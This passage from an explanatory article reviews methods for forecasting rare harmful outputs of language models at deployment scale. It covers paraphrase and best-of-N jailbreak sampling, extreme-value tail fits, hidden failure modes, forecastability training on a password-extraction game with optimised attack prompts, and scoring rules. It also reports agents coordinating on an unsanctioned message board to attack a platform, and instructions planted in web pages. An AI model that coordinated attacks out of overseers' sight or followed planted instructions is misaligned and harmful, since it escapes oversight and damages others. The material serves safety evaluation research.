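The lowest of these estimates, such as one in eight million, are far too small to verify by direct sampling, but the higher ones are easier to check. Angell and colleagues took 100 of the requests and sampled 100 responses to each original and to its riskiest paraphrase. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% for the originals to 61% for the paraphrases with Llama, from 5% to 31% with Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% with Qwen.

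This compares one original with the worst of 25 paraphrases, so an average paraphrase would move p by less. Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. In one request, the user wanted to "trick" a shop into a refund, but in the paraphrase the user wanted only help to proceed legally. Still, the shifts are far too large and common for a few loose paraphrases to explain.

The result matters for any forecast that uses only ten scores, because two testers could cover the same 1,000 topics in slightly different words, get different queries in the top ten, and therefore extrapolate different lines. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues found their forecasts sensitive to the particular evaluation set.

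### Forecasting unseen queries from the estimates

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to make a forecast. They split the 7,725 paraphrases at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% standing in for deployment. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with p no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

In the paper's graph, the forecasts follow the actual results closely at a range of thresholds, but the paper gives no error figure. The paper claims in its introduction to accurately predict both average and worst-case harm on unseen queries, but this experiment covers only the worst case.

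It is also a much easier test than those of Jones and colleagues. The extrapolation ratio is only about 2.3, and the method takes F directly from the evaluation data without fitting a tail. The forecast therefore assigns zero probability to any p above that of the riskiest evaluation query. In a random 30/70 split, the riskiest query overall has a 70% chance of landing in the larger part.

Almost all the deployment queries were new wordings of requests that also appeared in the evaluation set. Each request had 25 paraphrases, and the chance that all 25 fell on the deployment side was about 1 in 7,500. The experiment does support using sampled harmfulness estimates, instead of the fixed sentence, as the input to a forecast.

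### Many attempts at one request

A user can also raise the chance of a failure by repeating the same request. Forecasts of this effect use a small number of attempts at each request on a fixed list to predict what share of the requests will have produced at least one harmful response after many more attempts.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this on 159 requests from HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests. They made 100 attempts at each request and forecast the share of requests that would fail at least once in 1,000 attempts, a ratio of 10. Simply projecting each request's failure rate from the 100 attempts gives too low a forecast, because a request with no failures in those attempts is given a rate of zero and so is never predicted to fail.

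They assumed instead that the true rates vary across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Let R(t) be the share of requests that have not failed after t attempts. For a large number of attempts T, the beta assumption leads to

$$R(T)\approx R(t)\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where α depends on how many requests have rates close to zero, and the 100 attempts are enough to estimate it. For example, if 30% of requests have not failed after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 12% will not have failed after 1,000.

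Feng and colleagues tested 12 combinations of attack method, model and automated judge. The published errors of their forecasts average 1.66 percentage points, though their introduction gives 1.25. The simple projection missed by 12.04 points on average. The largest forecast error was 6.05 points, where they forecast 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high. Half of the true figures were above 97%, which leaves little room for a large error in points.

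Raising the number of attempts per request from 50 to 200 reduced the error from 2.3 points to 1.3. Cutting the list from 159 requests to 40 raised the error from 1.7 points to 2.9. The same formula can give the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen failure rate. In three examples that started from 200 attempts, Feng and colleagues predicted that 95% of requests would fail within 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

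A beta distribution implies that every request fails eventually. Feng and colleagues note that some requests may never fail, and they offer a version of the formula in which the failure rate levels off below 100%. Choosing between the two versions is difficult because 100 attempts will rarely distinguish a request that never fails from one that fails once in 10,000. The choice makes little difference at 1,000 attempts, where the second request has less than a 10% chance of failing, but it matters at a million, where that request is almost certain to fail.

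Researchers who test models on maths and programming face the same forecasting problem with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) compared several prediction methods on programming, maths and jailbreak benchmarks for which earlier researchers had recorded 10,000 attempts per problem. In the main comparison, each method used 10,000 attempts in total, or about 78 per problem, to predict pass@k for k up to 1,000.

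The most common method, which fits a straight line on logarithmic scales, did worst and often predicted that a model would solve more than 100% of the problems. An earlier method by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, which fits a distribution of success rates, gave estimates that were consistently too low at large k. Kazdan and colleagues came closest by fitting a beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and using most of the attempts on the problems that had proved hardest.

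Their explanation of why straight lines fail also applies to other extrapolations. If the unsolved share is the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small term that shrinks slowly, a line fitted to few attempts follows the large term, because the small one is not yet visible. After many attempts, only the small term is left, and the line has the wrong slope.

Kazdan and colleagues show their errors on real data in graphs, but they give figures for a simulation with four attempts per problem and k = 1,000. The typical error in that simulation was 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, compared with 5 to 17 for the earlier distribution method. The simulation was easy because the success rates came from a uniform distribution, which is a special case of the beta, and the correct answer was 99.9%. They acknowledge that 10,000 attempts can't resolve success rates below one in 10,000, and that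 AI companies need predictions for values of k several orders of magnitude higher than theirs.

Forecasts for repeated attempts seem to have much smaller errors than those for new queries, but they are also easier to make. They predict an average over requests the researchers already have, while worst-query risk depends on the most extreme query in a set nobody has seen. The models also treat attempts as independent, so they don't cover an attacker who learns from each refusal.

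The table gives average errors, all at ratios far below the 2.6 million for one day of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic.

| Study | Quantity forecast | Extrapolation ratio | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Worst-query risk, fixed sentence | 10 to 900 | Factor of 47 |
| Jones and colleagues | Behaviour frequency, keyword | Up to 1,000 | Factor of 6 |
| Jones and colleagues | Aggregate risk, fixed sentence | 10 to 500 (resampled above 100) | Factor of 19 |
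| Jones and colleagues | Worst-query risk, sampled responses | 1 to 100 | Factor of 1.5 |
| Jones and colleagues | Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 10 to 900 | Factor of 1.15 |
| Jones and colleagues | Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | Up to 1,000 | Factor of 11 |
| Angell and colleagues | Chance that a new wording exceeds a threshold | 2.3 | Graph only |
| Feng and colleagues | Share of requests that fail within 1,000 attempts | 10 | 1.66 points |
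| Kazdan and colleagues | Share of problems solved within 1,000 attempts | About 13 | Graph only |

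## What can make a forecast fail beyond the scale at which it was tested?

In the misuse tests of worst-query risk, the Gumbel-tail method gave more overestimates than underestimates, at extrapolation ratios of up to 900. A developer who wants a forecast at a ratio of a million needs to know whether the errors will keep that direction and how fast they will grow, which depends on what causes them. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum split the error into its causes. For a large evaluation set, the forecast score minus the highest score in deployment is approximately

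$$\widehat{Q}(n)-\max_{i\le n}\psi_i\;\approx\;T+C-G,$$

so a positive total means that the forecast is too high. The rank term T comes from chance variation in the top ten evaluation scores. The curvature term C depends on whether the tail bends. The occupancy term G is zero unless deployment contains a hidden failure mode that the evaluation set missed, and it can only push the forecast down.

All three can be measured in units of β, which is how much the score rises when the number of queries grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. In the worked example, each tenfold increase in queries added 0.3 to the score, so β is 0.13. On a straight tail, an error of +1β gives the same forecast as reading the correct line at 2.7 times the planned number of queries.

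### The rank term

The method treats the top score in 1,000 queries as a one-in-1,000 event, but its true rarity varies from one evaluation to the next. In one evaluation out of ten, the top score will be rarer than one in 9,500, and in another one out of ten, it will be more common than one in 435. On a logarithmic scale, the first error is much larger, so the two don't cancel. Averaged on that scale, the top score is a one-in-1,780 event, while the tenth-highest score is about one in 105, close to the one in 100 that the method assigns it. The fitted line therefore tends to climb too fast.

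With ten scores in the fit, Schwarzer and Niekum put the average overestimate at 0.28β for an extrapolation ratio of 2, 0.79β for a ratio of 10 and 2.26β for a ratio of 1,000. The overestimate therefore grows by about 0.73β each time the ratio increases tenfold. Because the forecast is a straight line, this growth continues at the same rate, and the average overestimate would be about 4.8β at a ratio of 2.6 million, which corresponds to one day of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic. Reading a correct line at about 120 times the right number of queries would give the same error.

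If the tail in the worked example were straight, the worst query in a billion would have an average score equivalent to p = 0.36, but forecasts from many fresh evaluation sets of 1,000 queries would have an average score equivalent to p = 0.56.

The rank term probably helps to explain why Jones and colleagues' worst-query forecasts tended to be too high, and why the excess grew with the length of the forecast. A developer can remove the average overestimate by changing the formula that turns ranks into survival probabilities. The rule (i − 0.5)/m reduces the overestimate.

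The overestimate is not a reliable safety margin, because forecasts scatter randomly around their average. No choice of formula removes this scatter, and it also grows with the ratio. Even the best unbiased estimate of β from ten scores on an exponential tail has a standard deviation of a third of β. Over a ratio of 2.6 million, that error alone gives the forecast a standard deviation of 4.9β, about as large as the average overestimate.

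### The curvature term

The forecast assumes that each tenfold increase in queries raises the score by the same amount. It will be too high (C positive) if these increases shrink at larger scales, and too low (C negative) if they grow. The developer observes the tail over only a tenfold range of queries, where a slight change in the increases is hard to distinguish from noise.

A larger evaluation set helps with some tails more than others. A normal tail straightens slowly further out, so going from 1,000 test queries to a million only about halves the bend relative to β. For Pareto and bounded tails, the bend relative to β stays close to the tail shape ξ however many queries the developer tests. As the worked example showed, even a small ξ can greatly change a forecast over six powers of ten.

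When a tail is slightly heavier than exponential, the rank and curvature terms partly cancel. The overestimate from the rank term grows by a fixed amount with each power of ten in the ratio, but the underestimate from the curvature term grows by an increasing amount. A forecast can therefore be about right at a ratio of 10 and far too low at a ratio of a million.

### The chance of missing a hidden failure mode

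The occupancy term comes from queries that the evaluation set doesn't contain. Let a fraction ε of all queries belong to a hidden failure mode. If queries arrive independently, all m evaluation queries miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is close to e^(−mε) when ε is small. By the same reasoning, at least one of the n deployment queries belongs to it with probability close to 1 − e^(−nε). The two sets are separate draws, so the probability that the evaluation misses the mode and deployment contains it is

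$$\Pr(\text{missed, then met})\approx e^{-m\varepsilon}\left(1-e^{-n\varepsilon}\right).$$

With 1,000 evaluation queries and a billion in deployment, the formula gives:

| Frequency of the mode | Absent from evaluation | Present in deployment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 0.00005 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
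| 1 in 1 billion | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Any failure mode with a frequency between three in a billion and one in 20,000 has at least a 95% chance of being missed by the test and then occurring in deployment. That range covers more than four powers of ten. The formula doesn't show whether any such mode exists.

How much missing a mode distorts the forecast depends on which risk the developer is forecasting. Suppose the queries in the worked example also include a mode that makes up one query in 100,000, perhaps requests in a language that the safety training barely covered, and that p is 0.9 on these queries. A billion deployment queries would include about 10,000 of them. The forecast of worst-query risk is 0.33, but the true value is at least 0.9. For aggregate risk, the mode adds about 9,000 expected failures to the 6,800 from the riskiest 1% of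 ordinary queries, slightly more than doubling the expected total. The error is far larger for behaviour frequency. The forecast is that one query in 36 billion has a p above 0.5, but the true figure is one in 100,000, about 360,000 times as many.

In this example G is about 17β. At a ratio of a million, the rank term overestimates by about 4.5β on average, which would make up only a quarter of the shortfall.

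### Why a better fit doesn't help

Two models can have identical scores on all 1,000 evaluation queries even though only one has a hidden failure mode. Any method that works only from those scores, however sophisticated, must give both models the same forecast, because nothing in the scores distinguishes them. If their worst queries in deployment score very differently, the forecast will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

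Recalibration, one of the usual remedies Schwarzer and Niekum discuss, compares past forecasts with what happened and corrects new ones, for instance by adding a constant or rescaling them. This can remove an error that is similar every time. If earlier models all had hidden modes of about the same severity, it would even correct for the average gap. But a new model's hidden mode may be much worse, or absent, and the uncorrected forecast is the same in either case.

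A larger k adds more scores to the fit, all from ordinary queries. This usually reduces the noise, but it also widens the stretch of tail over which a bend can distort the line. A generalized Pareto fit, which estimates the tail shape ξ instead of fixing it at 0, can follow a bend that appears in the evaluation scores. But a hidden mode produces no bend in those scores, because the evaluation includes none of its queries.

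### Errors on real conversations

To see which errors occur on real queries, Schwarzer and Niekum used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. They took the first English message from each conversation and scored it with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba. They then used the top ten scores from 5,000 queries to make forecasts for 50,000 others. For a straight tail, the rank term alone would give an average error of +0.79β.

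Of the five scores tried, only one, the probability that the reply opens with one of 38 offensive words, resembles a measure of unwanted behaviour. Two others measure how improbable the reply is under the model, per token (a word or piece of a word) or in total.

| Score | Average error, sampling with replacement | Without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, as rated by an automated classifier | +2.46β | +1.60β |
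| Length of reply | +1.85β | +0.96β |
| Improbability of reply, per token | +0.83β | +1.13β |
| Probability of an offensive first word | +0.35β | +0.06β |
| Improbability of reply, in total | −0.66β | not given |

Four of the five average errors are positive. Schwarzer and Niekum favour the explanation that the scores have a ceiling. The top ten of 5,000 scores cover events between one in 500 and one in 5,000, while the highest of 50,000 is roughly a one-in-50,000 event. If the scores approach an upper limit between those frequencies, the forecast line keeps rising after the real tail has levelled off.

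To check this, they repeated the analysis on random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, which have a definite ceiling. Subtracting the rank term and their estimate of the curvature term left an error of +5.65β. The leftover errors for length, offensive words and toxicity were also positive, at +2.36β, +3.36β and +7.80β, while a Pareto tail gave about −0.7β. Using more evaluation queries at the same ratio didn't bring most of the errors closer to +0.79β, and this result is also consistent with a ceiling.

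The leftover errors are much less certain than the totals, though. For reply length, the estimated curvature term ranged from −4.71β to +2.48β depending on how much of the tail was used to estimate it. A ceiling seems a reasonable explanation, but these data can't clearly distinguish it from ordinary curvature. The small total for offensive words is also less reassuring than it looks, because in the same breakdown a large negative curvature term and a large positive leftover happen to cancel.

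The same analysis shows that the effect of increasing k can be unpredictable. For reply length, the average error passed through zero at around k = 100 and was −1.51β at k = 500. For per-token improbability, the average error rose from +1.13β at k = 10 to +6.65β at k = 500.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested eleven models, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, on WildChat messages marked as toxic. They again scored the probability of an offensive first word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one test of Qwen3-0.6B, with 250 evaluation prompts, 2,050 deployment prompts and 50 scores in the fit, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose this case to illustrate a large error, but it was only the ninth-largest underestimate of 40. With 5,000 evaluation queries, the same model and a similar score had given a slight overestimate. The much smaller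 evaluation sets may explain the difference, but a developer who had seen only one of these results would have been misled about the direction of the error in the other.

### Training a model to be easier to forecast

If a model's ordinary scores can't be used to predict its rare ones, a developer can try to change the model so that they can. Schwarzer and Niekum call this forecastability training. At each step, they randomly split a set of queries into a small evaluation part and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the evaluation part, measure its squared error on the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce that error. In their main version, they block the part of the adjustment that would reduce the error by raising a query's risk, and they penalize changes to the model's normal behaviour.

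In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B's system prompt contained a secret password and an instruction never to reveal it. Each query was an attempt to extract the password, and its score was based on the probability that the first token of the reply was the password. Most of the queries were ordinary jailbreaks, but three in every 935 ended with text that a computer search had optimised against the model. A random evaluation set of 44 queries missed all three about 87% of the time, leaving them among the 891 deployment queries.

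The researchers trained the model on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others. Forecastability training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, making the typical error about eight times smaller. The squared error fell by less than a factor of 6 when they instead trained the model to leak less, recalibrated the forecast, or did both. Forecastability training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as training directly against leaks.

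It seemed to do this with much less disruption than direct training. On ordinary prompts, the model's probabilities for the first token it generates, which normally opens a section of private reasoning, moved over a hundred times less. But at the first token of the reply, with reasoning switched off, the difference was only about twofold. In a first run on an 8-billion-parameter model, the squared error fell by a factor of only 1.44, which Schwarzer and Niekum attribute to a small initial error and too little training. After they strengthened the system prompt and made new optimised attacks, the factor was at least 131 at all four model sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

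The second experiment used a small neural network instead of a language model. The network steered an agent across an 8-by-8 grid to a goal in at most ten moves. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% were full of them. The score was regret, the return that the agent lost by not acting optimally. An evaluation set of 96 layouts usually had no trap-filled ones, while a deployment set of 1,920 had about three.

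Here, forecastability training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training to improve the agent's performance cut it by a factor of 15. When the researchers also recalibrated the forecasts, forecastability training cut the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training. Forecastability training also reduced the worst regret to less than a third of its original value, a larger improvement than ordinary training achieved.

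In both experiments the extrapolation ratio was about 20, and the researchers had built the queries so that the original forecasts would fail. The tests used new passwords and layouts, but they were of the same kinds as those in training. The method needs scores for a full simulated deployment during training, so a developer couldn't apply it directly to a billion queries. Schwarzer and Niekum expect it to be most useful where someone needs many forecasts from small evaluation sets. It could reduce the error from a rare kind of query that the developer knows about and has put into the training data, but the experiments provide no evidence that it helps with kinds nobody has thought of.

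### Predictable but unsafe

A model can be perfectly predictable and still dangerous, for example if its worst query has a p of 0.9 and the forecast is also 0.9. Training for predictability alone can produce such a model. It can correct a forecast that is too low by making ordinary queries riskier, which raises the line, or one that is too high by making the worst queries riskier.

Schwarzer and Niekum saw this happen in the password game. When they trained without blocking adjustments that raised risk, and kept the same split between evaluation and deployment queries throughout, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability on new passwords rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

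The block makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because every query depends on the same parameters and lowering one score can raise another. A gentler version of the training, meant to change the model as little as possible, cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts. But in each of the 40 WildChat test sets, at least one prompt became riskier, in the worst case by a factor of about ten, though the highest probabilities still mostly fell.

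A model can also become easier to forecast without its tail becoming any straighter. If training lowers the top log-probabilities and squeezes them together, the forecast error shrinks because the values span a smaller range. In a later version of the password game, with a stricter system prompt, the main method reduced the squared error by a factor of 185. After the researchers adjusted for the squeezing, the factor was 0.20, so the forecasts had become worse relative to the spread of the scores. They treat the adjustment as a diagnostic, not the true measure of accuracy. The squeezed model is still safer if its risks really are that low, but the gain then comes from the lower risk, and the ordinary scores may predict the rare ones no better than before.

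The score may also stop measuring the risk. In the password game, it covered only the first token, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in its reply. To test for this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of their 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where it appeared only after the first token, and the trained model leaked it in none. This is good evidence that the trained model had not learned to leak the password later. In the researchers' first attempts on the toxic WildChat prompts, the models stopped giving usable replies, and a model broken in this way may well still have a very low and predictable rate of offensive first words.

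### When the queries change

The forecasts so far assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same source. Some differences between the two are easy to correct for, but only if the developer knows how large they are. Suppose the upper tail consists entirely of jailbreak attempts, and these are known to be ten times as common in deployment as in the evaluation set. The developer can then read the line at 10n instead of n, which raises the billion-query forecast in the worked example from 0.33 to 0.44.

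A new kind of query is much harder to deal with, because even a tiny share of such queries can change the extreme tail. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures of distance, yet their tail quantiles can differ by an arbitrarily large amount if the deployment is large enough. If one query in 100,000 is of a new kind, a developer who compares 1,000 queries from each source will probably see no difference, but a billion queries would include about 10,000 of the new kind.

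They also deliberately created a shift in the password game. When they took the evaluation queries only from the mildest family of jailbreaks and the deployment queries from the rest, the original model's squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Forecastability training with the same mismatch reduced the error by about as much as it had without the mismatch. But they needed samples of the deployment queries to do this training, and a developer doesn't have samples from people who haven't started using the model.

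Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often represent future ones, and suggest using earlier traffic or a small beta test to build the evaluation set. They acknowledge that a beta test doesn't cover changes over time. Beta testers may also differ from the public, especially if the developer selects them or they know someone is watching.

Attackers will adapt their queries to the model's responses. In the forecast, n counts random draws from a fixed source, but an attacker who keeps the parts of a prompt that work and rewrites the rest is searching. A few thousand such attempts could find a query that would take billions of random draws to find. The optimised prompts in the password game give a rough idea of the difference between searching and drawing at random. In one test set from the version with the stricter system prompt, three prompts, probably the optimised ones, had leak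 probabilities above 0.1. Over 200 random splits of that set, the typical forecast error was about five orders of magnitude.

Once someone has found a query that jailbreaks the model, others can copy it. The query's share of traffic might then rise from one in a billion to one in a million, without any change in the model. The query's p stays the same, so worst-query risk doesn't change, but behaviour frequency and aggregate risk both rise.

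Ordinary users adapt too. Jones and colleagues note that people may use a model in new settings because of what they find it can do. If users find that a model reads medical records well, they will give it more of them, and its evaluation set may have contained none.

New tools can make a forecast fail even when the queries look the same and the model's parameters haven't changed. If a developer lets a released model browse the web, its input also includes pages that nobody tested, some of which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. The evaluation estimated elicitation probabilities for the model without browsing, so they may not hold once it can browse. Tools may also allow new behaviours, such as deleting files or sending messages. A score for dangerous text in a reply doesn't cover these, so the developer would need a new score and a new evaluation.

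### When failures are not independent

The formula for aggregate risk multiplies the (1 − p) terms, which is correct only if a failure on one query doesn't change the chance of failure on another. Coordination between agents can break this assumption. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on an attack by OpenAI's agents against the AI platform Hugging Face, describes agents coordinating through an unsanctioned message board. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack.

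If 1,200 agents each have a 0.001 probability of starting an attack when tested alone, and they act independently, there is a 70% chance that at least one starts an attack. The expected number is 1.2, and the chance of 700 is effectively zero. If the agents can instead communicate, and the total taking part reaches 700 whenever one or more of them start an attack, the chance of an attack is still 70%, but the expected number of agents involved is about 490. Each agent's average chance of taking part is then about 0.41, roughly 400 times the figure from testing it alone.

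Dependence can also make the formula overstate the chance of any failure. If the same 0.001 probability came from a single event that affected every agent, such as a faulty update, the chance of at least one failure would be 0.1% instead of 70%, but all 1,200 agents would fail together. A developer who tests agents one at a time would measure a p of 0.001 in all three cases.

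## How much does a successful test at an intermediate scale prove?

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but they expect the same linear trend to hold for billions of queries, which are only slightly further along the log-log plot.

There is a reasonable case that a successful test at an intermediate scale supports a forecast at deployment scale. If the tail keeps its form, each tenfold increase in queries adds the same amount to the score, whether from 1,000 to 10,000 or from 100 million to a billion, so the longer forecast needs no new parameters. The misuse tests also give some encouragement, because the average log error of the worst-query forecasts barely changed between 10,000 and 80,000 deployment queries when averaged over the four evaluation-set sizes. The error fell for sets of 100 and 200 queries and rose for sets of 500 and 1,000.

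But those deployments cover less than one power of ten, and a billion queries is another four powers of ten away. That distance looks short because the axis is logarithmic. A trillion queries is only three powers of ten further, so the same argument would justify a forecast at that scale almost as well. A better way to judge how far the line can be extended is to estimate how much the tail could bend without the test detecting it.

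### Tails that one test can't tell apart

In the worked example, the score at the one-in-1,000 level is −1.9 and the scale β is 0.13. If the tail beyond that level has shape ξ, the forecast score for n queries is

$$Q(n)=-1.9+\frac{0.13}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{n}{1{,}000}\right)^{\xi}-1\right],$$

which becomes the familiar straight line as ξ approaches 0. Converting the scores back into probabilities gives these forecasts of worst-query risk:

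| Tail shape ξ | 100,000 queries | 1 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.6% | 3.0% | 8% |
| −0.05 | 2.0% | 4.4% | 16% |
| 0 | 2.6% | 6.6% | 33% |
| +0.05 | 3.3% | 10% | 61% |
| +0.1 | 4.4% | 16% | 87% |

At 100,000 queries, the five tails give forecasts for the worst query that range from 1.6% to 4.4%. Chance alone produces a wider spread, because even if the tail is exactly straight, the worst query can easily fall anywhere between 1.5% and 8.3%. At a billion queries, the forecasts from the same five tails range from a jailbreak that usually fails to one that nearly always works.

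Suppose the developer runs the 100,000-query test and the worst query has a p of 2.6%, exactly as the straight line predicted. That result is 2.3 times as likely with a straight tail as with a heavy one (ξ = 0.1), but only 1.2 times as likely as with a bounded one (ξ = −0.1). A developer who initially considered the three shapes equally likely would now assign a probability of 44% to the straight tail, 37% to the bounded one and 19% to the heavy one. The 87% outcome is now less likely, but it is still a serious possibility.

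Repeating the test helps, but slowly. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of choosing wrongly in either direction, they need about ten independent tests to distinguish a ξ of 0 from 0.1, and about seven to distinguish it from −0.1. Each test needs 100,000 fresh queries, so ten tests need about a million. Distinguishing 0 from ±0.05 would take roughly four times as many tests.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the developer knew the exact level and scale of the tail at one in 1,000. In practice, the developer estimates both from only ten scores. At 100,000 queries, the error in the scale alone gives the forecast a standard deviation of at least about 1.5β, which is larger than the 1.2β by which a tail with a ξ of 0.1 departs from the straight line.

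Looking only at the worst query also wastes most of the test data. Of 100,000 queries, about 100 should score above the one-in-1,000 level. A generalized Pareto fit to those 100 scores estimates ξ with a standard error of about 0.1. Distinguishing ξ = 0 from ξ = 0.1 with the same 5% risks takes about 1,100 such scores by the standard large-sample formula, which again requires about a million queries.

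A developer who does this has turned the test into a larger evaluation set. That is probably the best use of the queries, because the new forecast can start from the one-in-100,000 level. But the new forecast has not been tested, and it still has to extrapolate across four powers of ten.

### A kind of query the test never includes

A bend in the tail shows up at least faintly in the test results, but a hidden failure mode may not show up at all. If one query in ten million belongs to such a mode, a test of 100,000 queries has a 99% chance of including none that do, while a billion deployment queries will include about 100.

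The million queries that could reveal a ξ of 0.1 would still have a 90% chance of including none that trigger this mode. The developer would need 30 million queries for a 95% chance of including at least one. Running the same 100,000 queries on ten models doesn't help either, because it adds no new queries.

However, the test narrows the range of frequencies at which a mode could easily go undetected. The top of that range falls from one in 20,000 to about one in two million, which cuts the range from roughly four powers of ten to roughly two.

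### Judging forecasts by the extreme cases

Comparing forecasting methods only on the cases where the model turned out to be dangerous backfires, even though the extreme failures matter most. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed why by simulating 10,000 outcomes from normal distributions whose mean changed from case to case. One forecaster knew the mean each time, another always predicted the long-run average, and an "extremist" knew the mean but deliberately added 2.5 to it, which was 2.5 times the outcomes' overall standard deviation.

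Over all the cases, the average error was 0.64 for the forecaster who knew the mean, 0.80 for the one who ignored it and 2.51 for the extremist. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lowest average error, at 1.16, compared with 1.35 for the forecaster who knew the mean and 2.04 for the one who ignored it.

Jones and colleagues correctly predicted 75% of the cases in which some deployment query rose above a p of 0.5, but a method that predicted such a crossing every time would score 100%. They tested only substances whose first 100 queries all stayed below 0.5, which doesn't cause the same problem because a developer would know those results before making the forecast.

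Choosing which forecasts to review by their outcomes can also discredit good forecasters. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 10% chance, for example, happen about 10% of the time. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that when reviewers look only at extreme events, even calibrated forecasts seem too low. An investigation that begins after a serious AI failure and considers only the forecast for that model would have this bias.

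Statisticians avoid the problem with proper scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known, and it is proper if forecasters can't lower their expected penalty by reporting something other than what they believe. Some proper rules give extra weight to the upper tail. When Lerch and colleagues used one of these, the extremist came last again, with a penalty of 0.575 against 0.018 for the forecaster who knew the mean. But the forecaster who ignored the mean scored 0.019, close to the best possible. The score removes the reward for exaggerating but barely distinguishes the other two forecasters.

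Lerch and colleagues also checked whether tail weighting makes it easier to detect that one of two forecasts is wrong. In samples with about five observations in the relevant tail, it generally gave no advantage over the ordinary logarithmic score. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, helps to explain why. When one of two fully specified forecasts is correct, comparing how likely each forecast made the data detects the wrong one at least as often as any other test with the same false-alarm rate. The estimate of about ten tests already assumes that comparison, so a better way of scoring the worst queries wouldn't reduce it.

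The penalty also has to match the quantity the developer is forecasting. Absolute error is lowest on average when the forecast is the median. The worst query stays below Q(n) only 37% of the time, so Q(n) is lower than the median. Jones and colleagues' log error therefore slightly penalizes even a perfect forecast of Q(n). The difference is small in the worked example, where Q(n) is 2.6% and the median worst query among 100,000 has a p of 3.0%.

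### Why no score can certify a tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no penalty on forecasts of ξ can be lowest, on average, at the true ξ for every distribution in a class that includes mixtures.

The proof mixes two populations of queries, one with a ξ of 0 and another with a ξ of 0.1, so that a share λ comes from the second. For any λ above 0, the heavier tail dominates far enough out, so the mixture has a ξ of 0.1. The difference between the expected penalties for answering "0" and "0.1" changes linearly as λ goes from 0 to 1. The penalty is lower for "0" when λ is 0 and lower for "0.1" when λ is 1, so the two penalties are equal at some λ in between. But "0.1" is the correct answer for that mixture, so it should have the lower expected penalty.

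Asking the forecaster to report more quantities doesn't solve the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb note that some quantities that can't be scored alone, such as expected shortfall (a measure of financial risk), can be scored together with another quantity. But they proved that, under mild conditions, no finite set of additional quantities makes it possible to score tail properties such as ξ.

A proper scoring rule for the full distribution has a similar blind spot. Let G be the distribution of scores for ordinary queries, F the distribution for a hidden mode, and H the true mixture, in which the mode has share λ. Write S(A, B) for the expected penalty when someone forecasts A and the truth is B. Brehmer and Strokorb bound the cost of including a mode that doesn't exist, and the same algebra gives a bound on the cost of leaving out one that does:

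$$S(G,H)-S(H,H)\;\le\;\lambda\,\bigl[S(G,F)-S(F,F)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the extra penalty the forecaster would receive if every query belonged to the mode. If the mode makes up one query in ten million, leaving it out of the forecast raises the average penalty by at most a ten-millionth of that amount. A developer could therefore get a nearly perfect average score with a forecast that misses the most dangerous queries.

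These results don't make all tail forecasts untestable. Quantiles can be scored, so a developer with enough queries can check a forecast of the one-in-100,000 level. In principle, the developer could also check the one-in-a-billion level, but that would require data from that far into the tail. The theorem also doesn't rule out estimating ξ by assuming that the tail follows a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, as in the calculation with 1,100 scores. But that assumption excludes most mixtures, and the developer is worried about a mixture of ordinary queries and a few very dangerous ones. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on judging probabilistic predictions, adds that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

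A related problem is that forecasts can be calibrated overall but not for extreme outcomes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) gives an example in which the forecaster blends the correct distribution with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. The forecasts pass the standard check because their errors cancel over all outcomes, but the errors don't cancel in the upper tail. If the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, the average forecast chance of exceeding 3 is 0.64%, while the true chance is 0.13%.

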